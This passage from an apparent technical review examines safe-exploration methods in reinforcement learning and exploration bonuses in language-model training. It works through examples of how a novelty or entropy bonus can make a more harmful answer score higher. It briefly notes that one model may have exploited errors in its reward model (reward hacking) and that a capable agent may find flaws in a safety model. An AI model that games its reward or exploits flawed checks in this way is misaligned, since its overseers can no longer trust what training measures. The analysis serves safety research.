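Exploring the whole safe set is useful if the task might change but is otherwise wasteful. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proposes reducing uncertainty only where it matters for the reward. Its agent looks for the best policy that might still prove safe, then gathers the data needed to check whether it is safe. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), the agent first learns about safety until the greatest uncertainty in the certified region falls below a chosen level, then pursues the reward.

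### Falling back on a known policy

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) present SOOPER, a method in which a known safe policy takes over when exploration becomes too risky. They object that ActSafe's first stage ignores the task, so the agent may perform very badly until that stage ends. SOOPER's agent instead pursues both the task reward and an uncertainty bonus from the first episode.

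Before each action, the program checks whether

cost so far + pessimistic estimate of future cost < d

The estimate assumes that the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the known policy. Suppose the limit is 25 and the agent has incurred a cost of 10. Ignoring discounting, it may take an action with an estimated future cost of 12, but the known policy takes over if the estimate is 16. The check works like a shield, but it limits the cost of the whole episode and uses a model that improves as the agent explores.

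The agent also practises inside its learned model. If the known policy would take over, the simulated run ends and the agent receives a cautious estimate of what that policy would earn from then on. The agent therefore learns to avoid takeovers when it can safely earn more by itself.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected cost stays within the limit in every episode if the model is calibrated and the known policy is safe. As with a shield, no bonus can override the check, though a large one can waste time by causing more takeovers. They also prove that the agent's average shortfall in reward shrinks towards zero over many episodes if the environment is regular enough to learn quickly.

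SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five simulated tasks and earned at least as much reward as the other methods that did so. In each task, the environment differed from the one where the known policy had been trained. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the known policy's reward and stayed within the limit in tests with five random seeds.

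The size of the bonus still affected performance on the cart task, where an intermediate weight worked best. With a smaller bonus, the agent explored too little to expand the safe region, and with a larger one, it explored so much that it collected less reward. The designer therefore has to tune the bonus, but a poor choice should reduce reward rather than safety.

### When the margins of error are wrong

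All these guarantees fail if the model understates its uncertainty. Suppose a policy has a predicted cost of 10 and its uncertainty should add 20, but the model adds only 10. The upper estimate is then 20, so the policy passes a limit of 25 even though its cost could be 30.

The exploration bonus can make mistakes in judging safety matter more. It leads the agent to the most uncertain policies that still pass the safety check. These are often close to the safety limit, where a small error in the margin can let an unsafe policy through. If the model wrongly rates a policy as safe with low uncertainty, the bonus for that policy is small, but the task reward may still lead the agent to choose it.

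The proofs in *ActSafe* and *SOOPER* rely on calibrated models, but their larger experiments estimate uncertainty from disagreement among neural networks. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. The larger *ActSafe* experiments also use a degree of pessimism set by hand, which isn't guaranteed to cover the true error. *SHAPO* (2026) instead measures uncertainty by how much a policy's estimated performance changes when its parameters change slightly. This may make an agent more careful, but it doesn't provide the margin of error that the proofs need.

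Experiments give some evidence of how well the approximations work. In one test, ActSafe trained for 300,000 steps in one simulated environment and then moved to another with different motors and floor friction. Without pessimism and an optimiser that keeps policies away from the cost limit, it did not always stay safe after the move. Even without a change of environment, the agent exceeded the limit during training when a Lagrangian method replaced that optimiser, despite the warm-up.

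SOOPER was fairly robust to a different error. Its proof assumes normally distributed noise added to the robot's movement, but the agent stayed within the limit on all five tasks when the team instead disturbed its actions by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. In a separate test, greater pessimism made the agent meet the limit more consistently but reduced its reward.

An agent with no safe starting policy and no prior knowledge of the environment has no safe way to collect its first data. Yang and colleagues call safe exploration "almost impossible" when the environment is completely unknown. A designer can train the first policy in a simulator or from recorded data, and Wendl and colleagues tried both for the race car. They trained one starting policy from about ten minutes of real driving, and SOOPER improved on it without exceeding the limit. But they had collected that driving data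 with the simulator-trained policy, so even this version began with a policy that could already drive the car.

An agent that learns a more accurate model can safely permit more policies. But as with shields, a more capable agent may also be better at finding the model's mistakes. None of these experiments varied the agent's planning skill while keeping the model fixed, so they don't show how much harm finding those mistakes can cause.

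## Exploration bonuses in language model training

Developers also add exploration bonuses when they train language models, but they don't use the safe starting policies and margins of error that ActSafe and SOOPER rely on. They mostly control the bonus by keeping it small compared with the main reward. These controls are meant to protect accuracy, so their effect on a safety penalty has to be worked out from the formulas.

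### Why training narrows a model's answers

In reinforcement learning on maths or programming problems, the model makes several attempts at each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. Suppose the model uses one sound method in 99% of its attempts and another in 1%. A group of eight attempts includes the rare method only about 8% of the time, so training mostly reinforces the common one.

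*Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang et al., 2025), a report on the first reasoning models from the company Mistral, explains how the usual algorithms add to this effect. To keep training stable, they stop pushing up the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) once it reaches about 1.2 times its old value. A token at 50% can rise to 60% in one update, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) show the narrowing in *Count Counts*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries, then tested it on databases outside the training data. When the model always chose its most likely next token, training raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 74.7%. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 varied attempts fell from 94.6% to 82.9%.

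### A bonus for improbable answers

Curiosity-Driven Exploration, which Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) present in *CDE*, pays the model for answers that it considered unlikely:

B = −(1/T) × Σ log(probability of each token)

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and B is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity. If the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, B is 0.11. If it gave every token 0.5, B is 0.69. The full reward is

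r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, ω is a weight that can change during training, and |r|/κ caps the bonus. Dai and colleagues used κ = 3 and α = 1. With ω = 1, correct answers earn between 1 and 1.33, and wrong ones between −1 and −0.67. A confident mistake therefore receives nearly the full penalty, while a hesitant one receives less.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and averaged its accuracy over four sets of maths problems:

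| Weight on the bonus | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% |
| Constant | 48.2% |
| Falling in a straight line | 48.7% |
| Falling along a cosine curve | 49.7% |
| High at first, then dropping abruptly | 50.6% |

A constant bonus brought no gain on average. The differences between schedules are small, and the paper gives only one number for each, so chance may explain some of them.

The bonus also helped keep the model's confidence informative. Early in training, correct answers had lower perplexity than wrong ones, a gap that later disappeared without the bonus but lasted with it.

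Dai and colleagues also tried a bonus for disagreement among several estimates of how well an answer would turn out. This bonus shrank during training without a preset schedule, much as a count-based bonus would. With 16 estimates, average accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.6%, but with two estimates it hardly changed.

### How far the cap protects a penalty

The paper says that the cap guarantees that the bonus cannot reverse the sign of the reward. By its own formula, this holds only if

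ω < κ

because the largest bonus is ω|r|/κ. The appendix writes the cap as κ|r| instead of |r|/κ, absorbs ω into κ and requires the result to be below 1, which gives the same condition.

Even when the sign is safe, the bonus can reverse the order of two penalised answers. Suppose a designer includes a safety penalty in r, so that one answer has a reward of −1 and a more harmful one has −1.4. With ω = 1 and κ = 3, the more harmful answer can earn a bonus of up to 0.47, which brings it to −0.93. If the other answer is so familiar that its bonus is close to zero, the more harmful one now scores higher. This can happen whenever the larger penalty is less than

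κ / (κ − ω)

times the smaller one, or 1.5 times with these settings. The cap grows with |r|, so among penalised answers, the worst ones can earn the largest bonuses. Dai and colleagues' experiments could not reveal this problem, because every wrong answer had the same reward of −1.

The sign of the reward also doesn't determine whether training encourages an answer. GRPO, the training algorithm used with this bonus, compares each attempt's reward with the group average. If four attempts are all wrong and earn bonuses of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30, their rewards are −0.95, −0.90, −0.85 and −0.70. After normalisation, their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, so training makes the most surprising wrong answer more likely despite its negative reward. The paper's proof also allows for this case. If all four attempts were harmful and carried the same penalty, training would reinforce the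 most unusual harmful attempt.

### Counting and filtering

Dai and colleagues first tried to count how often the model had written similar answers, using hashing to sort the answers into cells. Most answers fell into the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts were little help in identifying new answers.

Zhang and colleagues estimate counts with random coin flips instead. Each time a state occurs, the program flips 20 coins, scores each as 1 or −1, and trains a network to predict the results. The network cannot predict a fair coin, so it learns the average of the flips for that state. After n visits, the square of this average is about 1/n. It is 1 after one visit and about 0.01 after a hundred. For an answer with l tokens, the bonus is

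bonus = √((1/l) × Σ 1/n)

where the sum covers only tokens that pass three filters. The program keeps the tokens with the highest values (the top 30% in the maths experiments), discards isolated ones, and then removes material that has nothing to do with solving the problem, such as meaningless repetition or rare characters.

| Training on maths problems | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in many attempts |
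|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 40.5% | 65.8% |
| Bonus with all three filters | 42.2% | 67.4% |
| Bonus without the first two filters | 41.2% | 65.6% |
| Bonus without the filter for irrelevant material | 38.9% | 63.8% |

Without the last filter, the model did worse than with no bonus. In maths, this filter removes code that the model writes but cannot run. Such code is often novel but does nothing to solve the problem. A designer has to know in advance what kinds of useless novelty to look for.

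The team also raises the weight on the bonus over the first 10 updates and then gradually lowers it, but does not test this schedule in its ablations. According to the paper's formula, the weight was still about 44% of its peak when the main maths runs ended.

Unlike the cap in *CDE*, theirs applies to the advantage A, after the comparison with the group. In their experiments, the bonus could raise a positive advantage to at most 1.5A and a negative one to at most 0.5A, so training still discourages any attempt it would have discouraged without the bonus. If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, A and the cap are both zero, and the bonus cannot reinforce any of them.

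This is safer when all attempts are harmful, but it also removes the bonus on problems the model always fails, where exploration might help most. The order of two penalised attempts can still change, because an advantage of −1.5 can rise to −0.75, above an unchanged −1.

### Rewards for differing from other attempts

In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reward an answer for differing from the model's other attempts at the same problem. One version gives a higher reward when the answer has fewer word sequences in common with the other attempts. Another uses the fraction of the answer's formulas that appear in no other attempt, so an answer with three unique formulas out of ten scores 0.3.

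A 7-billion-parameter model trained with both measures averaged 43.1% on six maths test sets, compared with 40.7% when trained with a version of GRPO that has a looser limit on rare tokens. On three tests outside maths, the averages were 58.8% and 55.2% respectively.

Hu and colleagues limit the size of the bonus, reduce its weight over time and give it only for correct answers. When they rewarded diversity in all answers, or only in wrong ones, accuracy fell sharply and the model wrote extremely long answers, which earned it more of the bonus. A length penalty stopped answers from growing longer, but accuracy remained poor.

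They also describe the bonus as potential-based shaping, which should leave the best policy unchanged. The guarantee does not hold here. By their own derivation, the bonus over a whole answer adds up to

γᵀ × diversity of the finished answer

which differs from one answer to another. The potential would have to return to zero at the end for these differences to cancel. It also depends on the other attempts in the group, so it is not a fixed property of the text.

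Even if only correct answers earn the bonus, the model may accept more risk to get it. Suppose a reliable method always earns a reward of 1, while an unusual method works 90% of the time and earns an extra 0.2 when it does. The unusual method averages 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so training favours it. If the other 10% of attempts caused harm, the penalty for each would have to exceed 0.8 to reverse this, even though those attempts earn no bonus.

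### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability over many possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p × log p

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary, and p is each token's probability. Unlike the perplexity bonus, H doesn't depend on which token the model picks.

Rastogi and colleagues found that the effect of this bonus varied greatly with the training data. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model in two separate runs with the same bonus weight, one on maths problems and the other on a mixture of maths and programming. Entropy fell in the maths run despite the bonus, and rose out of control in the mixed run. A weight that suits one dataset may therefore be useless or harmful on another.

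They dropped the bonus and raised the limit on how quickly tokens can become more likely, from 1.2 to between 1.26 and 1.28 times the old probability for their main model. In the small-model tests, a higher limit maintained entropy on maths but let it decline on the mixture. Raising the limit adds nothing to the reward, so it cannot reward the model for a penalised answer.

Entropy bonuses can also work for short answers and fail for long ones. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, point out that a language model chooses from about 150,000 tokens, few of which make sense at any one point. If the bonus shifts a share ε of the probability to nonsensical tokens at each step, the chance of getting through T steps without one is

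(1 − ε)ᵀ

With ε = 0.001, this is 60% for 512 tokens but less than 2% for 4,096. The formula gives too low a figure if the model can sometimes recover from a bad token, but experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Small entropy bonuses helped on maths problems with a limit of 512 tokens. With limits of 4,096 tokens or more, every bonus weight the team tried reduced accuracy. On Countdown, a number puzzle, the largest weight, 0.01, cut accuracy from 64% to about zero.

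Their remedy calculates entropy only over the most likely tokens, which together hold 99% of the probability. Accuracy rose to 67.0% on Countdown and from 57.0% to 58.3% on maths. The restriction keeps out nonsense, but fluent harmful text may consist entirely of likely tokens.

### Optimism in preference training

Many tasks have no answer that a program can check. In preference training, a person or another model compares pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one wins. The language model then learns to maximise

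predicted reward − β × distance from the reference model

where the reference model is usually the version from before this training, and β here sets the strength of the pull towards it. An optimistic bonus raises the predicted reward of answers that the model has rarely tried, in case they turn out to be good.

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that the theory behind some earlier bonuses does not achieve this. Those bonuses favour reward models under which some policy could get a high score, net of the distance penalty. The penalty keeps that policy close to the reference model, so the bonus raises rewards for familiar answers. With the most common measure of distance, the bonus has no effect on the final policy. Li and colleagues note that the earlier methods could still work in practice, because their code used approximations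 that departed from the theory.

The simplest form of their own bonus trains the model to give lower probability to answers that the reference model gives often. They apply it only to the rejected answer in each comparison, so that it doesn't make preferred answers less likely. A Mistral model trained this way beat its original version in 81.0% of comparisons, up from 78.4% without the bonus. Performance was stable when the bonus was between a millionth and a hundredth the size of the main training loss, and fell when it was much larger.

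The effect on refusals would probably depend on the judge. When the judge compares a refusal with a harmful answer, the bonus further pushes down whichever one the judge rejects. Li and colleagues do not test such comparisons.

### Accuracy without a measure of harm

None of these studies reports rates of harmful outputs or refusals among its main results. *CDE* and *Count Counts* measure accuracy, while Hu and colleagues also had another model judge reasoning quality. Li and colleagues report reward scores, win rates and maths accuracy. Mistral's team also tested instruction following and the use of software tools, and both improved slightly.

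*TRE* includes a task called "Helpful and Harmless", but the task's score comes from a reward model trained on general preferences. The best method raised the average score of a small language model from 3.24 to 3.88, close to the top of the reward model's range of −3.5 to 4.0. This reward model supplied both the training reward and the test score, so the language model may have learned to exploit the reward model's errors. Huang and colleagues leave reward hacking outside the scope of their work.

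Every team except Li's also trained at least some of its models without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original model had learned to refuse dangerous requests, nothing in the reward would have preserved that behavior.

No published study appears to have trained a language model with both a safety penalty and a bonus for novelty, surprise or diversity, and measured harm with and without the bonus. Çağatan and Zhao come closest, using an entropy bonus in text gridworlds. A full test would also have to count refusals of harmless requests, because a model can avoid harm by refusing everything.

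### Surprise as a reason for caution

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) uses prediction error as a penalty when a language model writes many answers and a reward model picks the best. The more answers there are, the more likely the reward model is to overrate one.

The team trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. Its error is larger on unusual answers, where the reward model is less reliable. They then choose the answer with the highest

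reward score − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the caution. If an ordinary answer has a score of 1 and an error of 0.2, and a strange one has a score of 2 and an error of 1.5, λ = 1 gives them 0.8 and 0.5, so the ordinary answer wins.

The table shows accuracy when a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 512 answers to each problem:

| Test set | Reward score alone | Reward score minus error | Lowest error alone |
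|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The second network had trained only on GSM8K. On the other two datasets, ignoring the reward model worked best, which suggests that its scores were misleading there. Predicting the reward model's features also worked better than predicting a random network's outputs, as in random network distillation. On GSM8K, the best results with 512 answers were 81.0% with the reward model's features and 74.9% with the random network.

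These tests measured accuracy, and penalizing unusual answers may not prevent harm. A harmful answer that the model often gives would have a low error, and an excellent but unusual answer would lose points.

A caution term could cancel an exploration bonus in the same reward, just as a penalty for novelty could. Using the bonus during training and applying caution only when choosing a final answer would keep the two separate.

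### Normalising reward and cost separately

A safety penalty could also have its own place in group-relative training. The program would normalise reward plus bonus within each group, normalise cost separately, and combine them as

advantage = normalised reward and bonus − λ × normalised cost

A Lagrange multiplier could adjust λ. Normalising limits how much any bonus can count. In a group of eight, no attempt can have a normalised reward above √7 = 2.65, however large its bonus. If each harmful attempt costs 1 and each harmless one costs 0, the normalised cost of a harmful attempt depends on how many there are:

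| Harmful attempts out of eight | Normalised cost of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0 |

With λ above 1, a single harmful attempt always has a negative advantage. When some but not all attempts are harmful, the average advantage of the harmful ones is also negative, whatever the bonus, so a more capable model could not overcome this by earning a larger one.

However, the penalty on each harmful attempt weakens as harm becomes common. With four harmful attempts and λ = 1.5, one of them could have a normalised reward of 2.65 and a penalty of only 1.5, so training would reinforce it. When all eight are harmful, the penalty disappears and no value of λ can restore it. GRPO has the same problem when it adds reward and cost before normalising, because a cost that every attempt shares cancels out.

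Separate normalisation, as in *GDPO*, also discards the size of the cost, so a lone harmful attempt has a normalised cost of 2.65 whether its original cost was 1 or 100. Dividing costs by a fixed number instead of the group's standard deviation could preserve the difference, but the designer would then have to tune λ to suit that number.
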